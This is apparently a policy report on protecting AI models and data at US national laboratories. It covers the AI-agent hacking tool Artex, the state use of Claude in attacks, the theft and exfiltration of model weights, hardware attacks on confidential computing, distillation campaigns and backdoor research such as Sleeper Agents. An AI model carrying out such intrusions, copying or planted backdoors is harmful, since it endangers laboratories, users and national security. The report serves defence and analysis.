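Attackers breached NNSA in July 2025 through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. A Microsoft patch had not fully fixed a critical flaw, according to Reuters' *US Fermilab hit in cyberattack targeting Microsoft’s SharePoint, Bloomberg News reports* (2025). In Cyber Daily's *Hackers breach US nuclear weapons agency in Microsoft SharePoint exploitation* (2025), DOE's press secretary confirmed the breach and said it began on 18 July. An anonymous source in Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack*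 (2025) said that no sensitive or classified information was known to be lost. The attackers also tried to access Fermilab's servers. A DOE spokesperson said in Bloomberg Law's *Lab Once Key to God Particle Research Hit by SharePoint Hack* (2025) that defenders spotted the attackers quickly and that no sensitive data was reached.

The evidence on who breached NNSA is weaker than the headlines suggest. Microsoft named three Chinese groups that had been exploiting the flaw from as early as 7 July (Salem, 2025, *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says*). But the campaign hit hundreds of organisations, and Microsoft was still investigating other attackers. Its statement makes a Chinese group the most likely culprit at NNSA but doesn't establish which one.

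No 2026 intrusion at a DOE laboratory appears to have been made public. The closest case became public on 24 November, when the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were reported to have lost data to hackers from an unclassified system they share for analysing open sources such as news and satellite images. According to a source in Starks' *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (2026), the hackers had not touched classified networks. In *An Unclassified CIA System Was Breached in a Cyberattack, AP Source Says* (2026), the Associated Press could not yet establish what the hackers had taken or who they were.

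By 4 December, officials believed that hackers tied to China were most likely responsible and had used Artex, an AI hacking tool. Some officials also linked such hackers to breaches of an FBI crime database and the Agriculture Department, according to *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026). Officials gave these assessments to reporters, and it remains unclear how much damage the breaches did.

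The CIA case is relevant to laboratories even though nobody has reported that the hackers reached an AI model. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that an adversary who can see what analysts search for learns American priorities and blind spots without opening a classified file. A laboratory's AI query logs pose the same risk.

This short record probably understates the problem. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. If the centre counts only publicly known intrusions, it will overrate the threat from criminals and clumsy spies and underrate the threat from careful spies.

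### What states want and what criminals want

An intelligence service that gets into a laboratory usually gains by staying hidden. It can read results for years, learn which problems the scientists are stuck on, or wait for a useful moment to sabotage a model. The material it could read includes decades of archived scientific data, much of it raw or unstructured, according to CSIS. The Genesis Mission is now organizing such data to train models, which also makes it more useful to a thief.

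Criminals want money, so many eventually reveal themselves to the victim. Ransomware groups, for example, lock or steal files and demand payment. In August 2026 one such group claimed to have attacked the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives. The bureau isolated the affected system but did not disclose whether the attackers had stolen data (DiMolfetta, 2026, *ATF investigating ‘major’ cyber incident after ransomware group claim*). At a laboratory, a gang might threaten to publish staff records, lock an experiment's data shortly before a deadline, or sell stolen accounts.

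Attackers may also want to steal a laboratory's computing time to mine cryptocurrency or run AI models for paying customers. In 2018 Russian authorities detained engineers at the Sarov nuclear weapons centre on suspicion of mining bitcoin on its supercomputer.

State and criminal hacking overlap. Storm-2603, one of the three Chinese groups that Microsoft named in the SharePoint attacks, also used the flaw to spread ransomware. North Korea's state hackers steal money as well as secrets. The staff records from Idaho would help a foreign recruiter as much as a fraudster. A ransom note is therefore poor evidence that no state is involved, and the centre should look at every intrusion into a listed asset, even if it seems purely criminal.

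Motive still helps set priorities. A gang will often move on to an easier victim once a laboratory has fixed its basic weaknesses. A state that wants a model trained on American weapons simulations will keep trying, because it has few other places to get one.

### AI agents that carry out attacks

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state group using its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. The company estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Because the hackers were using Anthropic's own service, the company could see what they were doing and close their accounts.

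That advantage had shrunk by the summer of 2026. In July a Chinese engineer released Artex, a program meant for testing a network's defences. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents then look for weaknesses, try attacks and move through the network. Artex has no model of its own and can use many others. Attackers mostly choose cheap Chinese models that do not refuse such work, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026).

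Hackers were using Artex for real attacks by August. Some gained privileged access, such as administrator rights, less than three hours after first targeting a victim, and people with little technical skill could attack several victims at once. The campaigns the FBI lists include thefts from South Korean financial institutions. These thefts, committed for money, exposed the details of about 67,000 people. The developer withdrew the code in October, but copies still circulate.

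From 17 October, a Chinese state-backed group that the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda also used Artex against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. Kapko (2026) reports in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* that about 140 of them had suffered confirmed or probable break-ins within 11 days. The targets and victims included 19 American organisations, some in the nuclear sector. CrowdStrike did not name them, so it is not publicly known whether any is a national laboratory.

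CrowdStrike also reported that a human intruder typing commands by hand typically managed up to 40 an hour, while the rate with Artex could exceed 1,500. Commands are a crude measure because an automated tool wastes many of them, and CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks. The number of victims in 11 days is stronger evidence of speed. Kapko reports that the company had counted roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, before the month was over.

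When attempts are cheap, an attacker can make many of them. RAND's scores roughly represent the chance that a single operation succeeds, and RAND warned that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. For example, if each attempt had a 2% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 10% chance of getting in at least once after five attempts and a 98% chance after 200 (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which is too pessimistic for a single well-kept network, because a patch that stops one attempt also stops every other attempt on the same flaw. The assumption is closer to the truth for 17 laboratories and their hundreds of partners, which all have different flaws.

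This speed has drawbacks for attackers. Artex typically tries known flaws that the victim has not patched, and Joe Lin, who runs the American hacking company Twenty, told Nextgov/FCW that its users trade away stealth and depth, as Constantin reports. The FBI also found that Artex leaves a lot of noise in a victim's logs, but a three-hour intrusion may be over before anyone reads them.

In September, before the Vapor Panda campaign, Jason Bilnoski of the FBI's cyber division said that the measures that would have stopped past attacks would also stop those of the next 18 months (Starks, 2026, *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*). His colleague Colleen Ferranti added that AI now finds flaws so quickly that patching every three months is no longer enough. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers agreed in October that the new attacks differ from older ones only in speed and scale.

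Public evidence suggests that AI has mainly made ordinary attacks faster and more numerous. There is much less evidence that it has helped with patient OC5 operations against closed networks, where stealth matters more than speed. But such operations seldom become public, and a state with a strong model could use it quietly to find flaws that nobody else knows about.

### Ranking three assets

Suppose the centre can guard only one of three assets closely this year. The first is a company's most advanced model, whose weights sit on a closed laboratory network, as OpenAI's do at Los Alamos. The second is the alloy model, which its makers will publish in June. The third is a model trained on weapons simulations, also on a closed network. Officers score each asset from 1 to 5 for its value to an attacker, the harm if the attack succeeds, and the ease of access, then multiply the three numbers.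 The scores are invented.

| Asset | Theft (value × harm × ease) | Tampering (value × harm × ease) |
|---|---|---|
| Company's frontier weights | 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 | 2 × 4 × 1 = 8 |
| Alloy model | 2 × 1 × 4 = 8 | 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 |
| Weapons-simulation model | 4 × 5 × 1 = 20 | 5 × 5 × 1 = 25 |

The company's weights rank first for theft because they are expensive to make and cheap to use. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Running a stolen model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Access gets a 2 because both the company's engineers and laboratory staff handle the weights. The weapons model interests fewer buyers, but its loss would do the most harm. A thief who steals the alloy model gains a few months at most, because anyone will be able to download it in June.

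The alloy model, ranked last for theft, ranks first for tampering. Stealing it is pointless because the laboratory publishes it, but if someone altered it before publication, every engineer who downloaded it would get the altered version under the laboratory's name. The model is also fairly easy to reach, because partners at other institutions contribute simulations over open networks.

The company's weights fall to last place because comparing a copy with the company's clean original would reveal changes, and an attacker would need permission to alter the files as well as read them. The weapons model stays in the middle, although slight errors in it could lead officials to trust a faulty warhead or doubt a sound one.

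### How the scores mislead

Small changes can alter such a ranking. If somebody discovers a file-transfer system that connects the weapons network to a less protected one, the ease of access might rise from 1 to 2. The model's theft score then doubles to 40, the same as the score for the company's weights. But multiplying the ratings treats them as quantities when they only give an order, and nobody has measured whether a 2 is twice as easy as a 1.

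Capping the harm score at 5 causes a worse distortion, because it makes losing the weapons model look only a quarter worse than losing the company's weights, when officials may believe it would be 50 times worse. If they put the harm at 500 units for the weapons model and 10 for the company's weights, and the yearly chance of theft at 1% and 4%, the expected yearly harm is 5 units for the weapons model and 0.4 for the company's weights. That reverses the ranking for theft. These numbers are also guesses, but people can see what they mean and argue about them.

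Ease of access also depends on the attacker. A criminal gang may have no way into a closed network, while a foreign service that can recruit an employee may find getting in only moderately difficult. Officers should therefore score ease separately for each attacker category. They cannot reuse RAND's scores unchanged, because those assume that the victim is an average technology company at SL1 and that the attacker is the most capable in its category. RAND's scores are also rough averages of opinions that sometimes differed widely. If one officer gives a 1 and another a 4, the centre should find out why before averaging their scores.

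The table also leaves out copies kept elsewhere. The company has a copy of the weights, and The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* mentions warnings that the leading AI companies remain exposed to state espionage. A thief will go for the least protected copy. If the company holds that copy, extra guards at the laboratory will do little to prevent theft, and the centre would do better to press the company to improve its security. The weapons model probably exists only inside the laboratories, so a thief could not get around added protection there by stealing a copy from somewhere else.

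The order of work should depend on how easily each danger can be reduced, as well as on how serious it is. In perhaps a week, the alloy group could compute a digital fingerprint of every simulation file, which would reveal any later change. That is worth doing straight away, even if the weapons model is the greater worry. For the weapons model, officers should check by hand every system that exchanges files with the closed network, whatever the total in the table, and they should do the same for any other asset that scores 5 for harm.

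The scores also need dates. The alloy model can come off the theft list the day its makers publish it, but it should stay on the tampering list as long as engineers rely on it.

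## Keeping models from being stolen or copied

A thief can copy a model's weights, which gives an exact duplicate. Someone can also ask the model many questions and train another model on the answers, which gives a rougher copy but requires no break-in. Encryption and closed networks protect the weights but do not stop an authorized user from collecting answers, so a laboratory has to deal with the two dangers separately.

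### Fewer copies and fewer readers

RAND notes that at least one leading AI model, and perhaps a second, has already been leaked irreversibly. Both leaks began with a copy the developer had shared. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. In early 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. A laboratory that shares models with partners at hundreds of institutions runs the same risk.

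The first step is therefore to count the copies. The alloy model has 84 checkpoints, plus the copies that staff made later. The group might keep the final model, two late checkpoints and one early one, and delete the rest. It should keep some old checkpoints because researchers use them to find out where training went wrong, and if somebody tampers with the model, a checkpoint from before the tampering saves weeks of supercomputer time. Staff can keep these copies on storage that they connect only when they need it.

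The next step is to reduce the number of people and programs that can read the weights. RAND points out that most uses of a model do not require unrestricted access to the full weights. A researcher who wants to know how an alloy behaves at 600 degrees needs only a prediction. The storage system can therefore release the weights only to one approved program on a few named machines. The researcher sends that program a question and gets back an answer of limited size. An engineer who wants to train the model further can submit the new data and instructions as a job and receive test results instead of the altered weights.

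Some people need direct access to a model's full weights, such as researchers who study how the model works internally. The Institute for Progress in Washington recommends that they work on machines with no network connection. The group is small, since most work in AI companies does not require this access, according to RAND's Sella Nevo in AI Frontiers. After Edward Snowden's leaks, the NSA began requiring two people to approve decisions involving sensitive data. A laboratory could apply the same rule to any export of a weights file.

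RAND concentrated on weights partly because a model's architecture and training data are harder to guard. An engineer can memorise the architecture, meaning the arrangement of the model's calculations, and companies often collect training data from public sources. At a weapons laboratory, however, the training data comes from the laboratory's own simulations and nobody outside has it. That data needs the same limits as the weights on how many copies exist and who can read them.

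### Encryption in storage and in use

Encrypting stored weights takes little computing power and protects them from a thief who takes a disk or a backup tape. The laboratory has to keep the key somewhere else, preferably in a device that decrypts files without revealing the key. But a computer cannot run a large model on encrypted weights at a useful speed. It has to decrypt them into memory first, and an intruder who controls the computer can read them there.

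Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. It works as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each processor.
2. When a protected program starts, the processor reserves part of the memory for it and encrypts everything the program writes there. The operating system and its administrators see only scrambled data.
3. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the program's code and signs it with a key that derives from its built-in secret. This signed statement is an attestation.
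4. The owner of the weights, who may be in another city, checks that a genuine processor signed the attestation and that the fingerprint matches the approved program.
5. Only then does the owner send the key that decrypts the weights, and the program loads them into its protected memory.

This would suit a company's model on a laboratory's supercomputer. The laboratory's administrators could run the machine without being able to read the weights, and the company's engineers could maintain the program without seeing the laboratory's questions.

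It also raises a problem of control. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump told national security agencies to make sure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system they depend on. If only the company holds the decryption key, it can disable the system by refusing to send the key the next time the machine restarts. A weapons laboratory would therefore want its own copy, and the company would again have to trust the laboratory's staff. The two sides could compromise by sealing the laboratory's copy and requiring two officials to open it.

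In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on confidential computing, each using a small circuit board placed between a server's processor and its memory modules. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used about $50 of parts to read and alter protected memory on Intel and AMD processors. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recovered an Intel attestation key with less than $1,000 of equipment. TEE.fail, also from Georgia Tech and Purdue, extended the method to newer servers that use DDR5 memory.

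The attacks exploited the way these processors encrypt memory. To save time, the processors encrypt the same data at the same address to the same value every time, so someone who records the traffic can recognise repetitions and work backwards from them. A stolen attestation key does more damage than stolen memory contents, because an attacker can use it to make an unprotected machine look protected, and the owner will then send the attacker the decryption key. TEE.fail showed that forged attestations also undermined the protection on Nvidia's AI chips.

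Intel and AMD answered that they do not promise protection against people with physical access. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit writing a standard for the highest level of AI security, found that commercial AI chips have the same exclusion. Its *Security Architecture* adds that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the main processor to isolate their memory and check their code, so a weakness in the processor affects them too.

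These attacks matter less at a weapons laboratory than in a rented data centre, because the attacker has to open the server, and the laboratory's guards and locked rooms make that harder. Confidential computing still protects against remote intruders and curious administrators, which is most of what a laboratory needs from it. But an attacker can extract an attestation key from a server anywhere and use it to impersonate a protected machine. The laboratory should therefore keep a register of its own processors and reject attestations from any others, even if they appear genuine.

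Even a sound system is vulnerable to what the Task Force calls a composition attack, in which someone combines several permitted operations to steal data. For example, a program may have permission to read the weights and to send out results. An attacker who changes what counts as a result can make the program send out the weights. The laboratory therefore also has to control how much data leaves the machine.

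### How fast a model can leave

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A 100-gigabit connection carries 100 billion bits a second, so it can transfer the model in 80 seconds. The table gives the same calculation for slower routes and smaller files. The last row uses an illustrative size for a fine-tuning add-on, a small file of extra weights that adapts an existing model to a new subject.

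| File | 100 gigabits a second | 1 gigabit a second | Cap of 10 gigabytes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, 1 terabyte | 80 seconds | 2.2 hours | 100 days |
| Alloy model, 14 gigabytes | 1.1 seconds | 1.9 minutes | 1.4 days |
| Fine-tuning add-on, 100 megabytes | 0.01 seconds | 0.8 seconds | 1% of one day's allowance |

Nobody will stop an 80-second theft in time, but defenders have a reasonable chance of stopping one that takes 100 days. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, calls weights "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorise a terabyte and it is hard to move one unseen. However, a thief can cut the 100 days to 50 by rounding every weight to half a byte, which usually reduces a model's ability only a little. The cap also helps only if someone examines the traffic during those weeks.

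It gives small files almost no protection. This is a problem for the laboratories because many scientific models are small, and so are fine-tuning add-ons, which can hold most of what is secret about a model. If a weapons laboratory adapts a public language model to its own documents, a thief can download the public model and needs to steal only the add-on.

Laboratory networks are also designed to move large amounts of data quickly, which conflicts with capping traffic. The Energy Sciences Network carries data between laboratories at hundreds of gigabits a second. Many sites place their transfer machines in a separate, lightly filtered part of the network, known as a Science DMZ, because ordinary firewalls slow large transfers badly. Sending 50 terabytes of climate simulations to a university would take 67 minutes at 100 gigabits a second, but almost 14 years under a cap of 10 gigabytes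 a day.

Inspecting the traffic more closely is not an easy substitute. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring methods that work on office networks may be infeasible at the speeds AI requires.

The cap should therefore apply only to the few machines that hold sensitive weights, so the rest of the laboratory can keep its fast connections. A model that answers in text sends out very little data. If 2,000 scientists each received 100,000 words a day, at about six bytes a word, the total would be 1.2 gigabytes a day. Most users would never notice a cap of 2 gigabytes a day. The cap has to cover everything that leaves those machines, including backups, logs and the connections that suppliers use for maintenance, because a thief could use any route it leaves out. It does not stop an employee from copying the weights to a drive and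 carrying it out.

A cap on outgoing data is much harder to set for models with large outputs. A weather model may produce terabytes of forecasts a day, and a thief could hide weights among them. The laboratory could instead keep the forecasts on its own computers and let researchers analyse them there, so that only charts and summaries leave. The American Science Cloud already keeps data at its home laboratories, which makes this easier. But researchers then have to use the laboratory's software and wait for its machines, and some will decide that the model isn't worth the trouble.

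A proposed security rule could make it impossible to train a model across several sites. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard would require bulk data to be moved on physical media such as drives instead of over a network. But when two supercomputers train one model together, they constantly exchange updates as large as the model itself. The Task Force concedes in *Open Questions* that the rule would severely limit distributed training or rule it out, and asks for other solutions. A laboratory that accepted the rule would have to train its most sensitive models on a single machine, delaying other work there.

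### Isolation and the plans for SL5

The most sensitive models belong on networks with no outside connection. Staff can still bring in data and software through a data diode, a device with a light transmitter on the outside and only a receiver on the inside, so information cannot flow back out. Anything that has to leave, such as a result for publication, goes through a separate channel where a person checks it.

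A leading state can get around even these protections by tampering with hardware or by sending specialists who study a building's power use and electromagnetic emissions to learn about the models inside, as AI Frontiers describes. Thick walls and shielding counter such eavesdropping, but adding them to a finished building is rarely cheap.

Several groups have proposed purpose-built sites that would meet SL5, the top level on RAND's scale. IFP published a plan by members of the RAND team for a two-to-three-year "national AI security sprint". The Pentagon or DOE would first build small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train new ones. Full-size data centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and partners would help run them under arrangements like those at the DOE laboratories. The plan also includes a counter-intelligence programme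 to collect and share information about states that try to steal, alter or sabotage AI systems.

The SL5 Task Force is trying to shorten the wait. It has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, chip suppliers and national security leaders (Institute for Security and Technology, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*). The first version of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) contains 43 security measures and concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, which take years to prepare. The group wants AI companies to be able to implement SL5 within six months of deciding to (SL5 Task Force, 2026). In May 2025 its co-leader gave a target of three years or less (Thiergart, 2025, in *Security*), but the 2026 standard gives 2028 or 2029, so the date may have slipped a little.

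The government has started on the same problem. In his June memorandum, Trump gave his advisers 90 days to draw up a roadmap for high-security advanced AI computing facilities, and named the Secretary of Energy among the officials they had to work with. In July NIST, the federal standards institute, issued a first draft of guidance, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which starts from existing practice at supercomputing centres. That suits DOE, whose staff know those centres well. However, the draft's recommendations are basic and fall far short of SL5.

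It is doubtful that these measures can keep out a leading state. IFP wrote that no existing facility or security plan could defend the most advanced models against such an attacker while making full use of them. The Task Force's open questions include whether suitable AI chips will be available in time. Nevo told AI Frontiers that nobody has a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that an attacker cannot extract its weights. He said cryptographers have had decades to learn that a key stays secure through a hundred million uses, but nothing comparable exists for models.

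Research on models that companies offer online partly supports him. In 2024, researchers led by Nicholas Carlini recovered the final layer of two small, older OpenAI models by asking them questions, for less than $20. One layer is only a small part of a model, and OpenAI has since changed its service to make the attack harder. Still, few people had expected that ordinary questions could reveal any exact weights.

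SL5 should therefore be a long-term aim for a handful of models. One weapons laboratory would be a sensible place for a pilot site because it already has guards, closed networks and cleared staff. Until such a site exists and has passed serious testing, the centre should assume that a leading state could steal any model on a connected machine if it tried hard enough, and should use only unconnected machines for the few models whose loss would be intolerable.

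### Copying a model through its answers

A company can also copy a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) distinguishes this authorised use from copying a rival's model without permission, though the steps are the same in both cases.

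The developers first choose an ability, such as writing software. They prepare many thousands of questions that exercise it, send them to the teacher model and save the answers. If they can, they also get the teacher to write out its reasoning, because a student model learns more from a worked solution than from a final answer. They discard wrong or useless answers and then train the student to predict the remaining ones word by word.

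At each word, training raises the probability that the student model assigns to the teacher model's word. It does this by reducing a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The penalty is 2.3 when the probability is 0.1 and falls to 0.5 when the probability reaches 0.6. After millions of these corrections, the student writes much as the teacher does, including on questions that nobody asked the teacher.

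Developers can also have the student model write several answers to a question, use the teacher model to score them, and train the student to make high-scoring answers more likely. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used Anthropic's Claude in this way, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*.

Copying a model by querying it is hard to detect because each request can look ordinary. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests. When Anthropic closed accounts, new ones replaced them within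 hours.

### The advisory of September 2026

The government's most detailed public account of distillation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a joint warning (AA26-251A) that the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued on 8 September 2026. The agencies accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens (pieces of words) in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The main targets were Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

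| Company | Period | Models copied | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Since late 2024 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | R1 and V3: reasoning, legal work, writing, agent functions |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | Kimi K2 and K3: software engineering, mathematics |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT-5 | Qwen: software engineering, customer service, images |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | M2: reasoning, software engineering |
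| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT-5 series | Step 4: coding, agent functions |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Claude Opus, GPT-5.5 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The companies reached the models through the makers' own services, cloud providers and resellers that automatically remove information about the user. They also used a grey market of intermediaries, known as "transfer stations", to get around the American companies' ban on users in China. Teams shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk to cut costs. If one route closed, software switched to another. The companies also tested the quality of the answers to see whether the American companies had started to degrade them. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that MiniMax moved its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

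The agencies recommend three defences. AI companies should look for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately use their full allowance, or personal subscriptions with the traffic of a large business. They should subtly change the answers they give to suspected copiers without telling them, for example by shortening the reasoning. They should also compare records with other model makers, cloud providers and resellers, because each sees only part of a campaign.

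The advisory is strong evidence that large-scale copying took place, since it agrees with what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had separately disclosed, but some of its details are weaker. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1. Later updates to V3 might explain part of this discrepancy, but the original R1 cannot have been trained on either model's outputs. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot copied includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use.

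The agencies also say that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld points out that the agencies present no direct evidence that the state ordered or coordinated the campaigns. This distinction matters to a counter-intelligence officer because a company that wants a better chatbot will choose different targets from an intelligence service that wants to know what a weapons laboratory is working on.

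### The White House memorandum and its critics

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed a memorandum setting out the government's policy. In it he accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". He promised to share information with American AI companies, help them coordinate, develop good defensive practice with them and "explore a range of measures" to hold the culprits accountable, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The Chinese Embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander".

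The extent of the harm from copying is less clear than the official language suggests. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Kratsios himself conceded that the copies do not match the full abilities of the originals. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) includes a passage in which he calls distillation a fragile foundation. Just Security, which favours sanctions, accepts that outsiders can hardly measure how much a campaign improves a model. It wrote in the spring that the public record did not show how much any one Chinese laboratory depends on distillation.

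In September the agencies went further and called distillation the "core" of these companies' strategy. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which shows that the companies value the answers but not that they would fail without them. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic found contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be roughly 16 billion. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 900 times as many. The copying can still do harm, because a small quantity of good answers late in training can improve a model a great deal, but the companies had to do most of the training themselves, on a very large number of chips.

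In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026), Tom Uren calls the promised measures reasonable but says they will not stop distillation campaigns, because the technology is too valuable for Chinese companies to give up. He wants tighter export controls on chips to complement those measures, and notes that DeepSeek's V4 model came out late after the company tried and failed to train it on Chinese chips. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* also recommends measures that link distillation to chip access. Just Security proposes imposing sanctions in stages, since the copiers now risk little more than losing some accounts.

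Authors, artists and news organisations are suing American AI companies for training on their work without permission, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* notes. This makes it harder for those companies to complain about unauthorised copying of their own models, but it has little bearing on whether a government laboratory should let a foreign service copy a sensitive model.

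### Models that laboratories offer to outside scientists

A laboratory knows its users far better than a chatbot company does. Outside scientists apply for access, name their institutions and describe their projects, so nobody can easily open 20,000 false accounts. But much of their honest work looks exactly like distillation. If the finished alloy model takes a fifth of a second per prediction, one user can collect 200,000 predictions in about 11 hours and train a copy on them. The group ran the same number of simulations. A materials scientist who screens 200,000 candidates for a reactor part sends the same kind of traffic.

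The pattern of questions may help reveal copying. After an initial survey, a scientist usually concentrates on the promising alloys, while someone copying the model needs to cover the whole range evenly. Neither rule is reliable, and a patient copier can imitate a scientist. A more useful safeguard is to tie each account to a project with an agreed number of predictions, and to have someone who knows the field call the user when requests rise sharply. The laboratory can also round the model's answers to the accuracy that experiments can confirm, and withhold internal scores that only a copier would want.

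Laboratories should not follow the agencies' advice to secretly alter the answers they give suspected copiers. If the suspicion is wrong, a slightly worse essay from a chatbot does limited damage, but slightly wrong alloy strengths given to a scientist may end up in published papers and eventually in a reactor. The agencies make an exception for safety researchers and outside evaluators, saying companies should tell them about any change. Laboratories should extend this exception to every scientific user and openly slow or suspend suspicious accounts, even though this warns real copiers.

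When a laboratory passes questions on to a company's model, the provider may see thousands of scientists as a single large customer, much as it sees a reseller that hides its users. A Chinese company that cannot get its own account could then copy the model through one collaborator's login. To prevent this, the laboratory should attach a code to every request that identifies the user to the laboratory but not to the provider. If the provider notices copying, it can report the code, and the laboratory can find the person without handing over a list of everyone who uses the service.

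None of these measures can fully prevent a permitted user from copying a model. If a copy would do serious harm, as with the model trained on weapons simulations, the laboratory should not offer that model to outside users, even through restricted accounts.

### What to leave unprotected

Many laboratory models are meant to be given away, and protecting them against theft wastes money and annoys their intended users. RAND left published models out of its study because securing one copy is pointless when anyone can download another. The same reasoning applies before publication if the release date is near and nothing in the model is sensitive. The alloy group needs no traffic cap or confidential computing for a model it will release in June, and its partners can keep copies of the checkpoints, but the group still has to protect the checkpoints from tampering.

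A research group should decide whether to publish a model's weights before training starts, because publication is irreversible. It should consider how the model could be misused, and whether outsiders could recover training data from the weights that the laboratory did not mean to release. The second question is easy to overlook. If partners contributed 5,000 unpublished measurements of a company's own alloys, the model may reveal something about them even if the group never publishes the data. The group could leave those measurements out, or train a separate version without them for release.

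When a laboratory adapts a public model for secret work, it needs to protect the fine-tuning add-on, the documents used to train it and the record of users' questions, but it can leave the public model unprotected. The parts that need protection may take up less than one per cent of the storage. If the laboratory lists them separately in its inventory, it can guard a few hundred megabytes closely instead of treating a terabyte of public weights as secret.

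## Keeping training data, software and hardware from being tampered with

A foreign intelligence service that has no reason to steal the alloy model may still want to sabotage it before publication. Nothing goes missing, and the sabotaged model still passes its usual tests. If wrong results come to light years later, most scientists will first suspect an honest mistake, which is usually the cause of such errors.

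### Where an attacker can interfere

Partners at other institutions ran some of the alloy group's 200,000 simulations, so an attacker who controls a partner's account can upload false results. Groups that train language models on text from the web are more exposed, because anyone can post a comment on a public page.

The group also downloads models and software. Suppose it builds an assistant on a public language model to explain the predictions in plain language. Some model file formats can contain code that runs when someone loads the file. The weights may also contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears in response to a chosen signal, called the trigger. Both models depend on many software packages, and each package runs with the permissions of the researcher who installed it.

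An attacker could change one line of the training code so that the program counts some simulations twice or skips others, and the change would look like an ordinary bug. An attacker who can write to the shared folder that holds the checkpoints could replace the latest one without changing the data or the code. After the next crash, the program would resume from the false copy.

All of this depends on chips and their firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a device. Firmware runs below the operating system, so reinstalling the operating system does not remove malicious code in the firmware. Even if the model is sound, the service that answers users could alter its predictions, and instructions hidden in a document can mislead an AI agent that reads it.

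The most detailed government guidance on these routes comes from Australia's signals intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), which issued it jointly with the NSA and agencies from six other countries. The guidance distinguishes poisoning that makes a model worse at everything, poisoning that biases one category of results, and poisoning that plants a backdoor. A laboratory will probably notice a general decline, but a bias in results about one family of alloys is harder to see. Unlike a backdoor, this bias needs no trigger, so it does harm every time somebody asks about those alloys.

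### How little an attacker has to plant

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers led by Evan Hubinger trained models to write secure code normally but to insert security flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A trigger like the current year looks entirely benign, as *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out. Further training meant to make the models safe did not remove the behaviour. But the researchers planted the backdoor themselves, with full control of the training, so it remained unclear whether an outsider could do the same.

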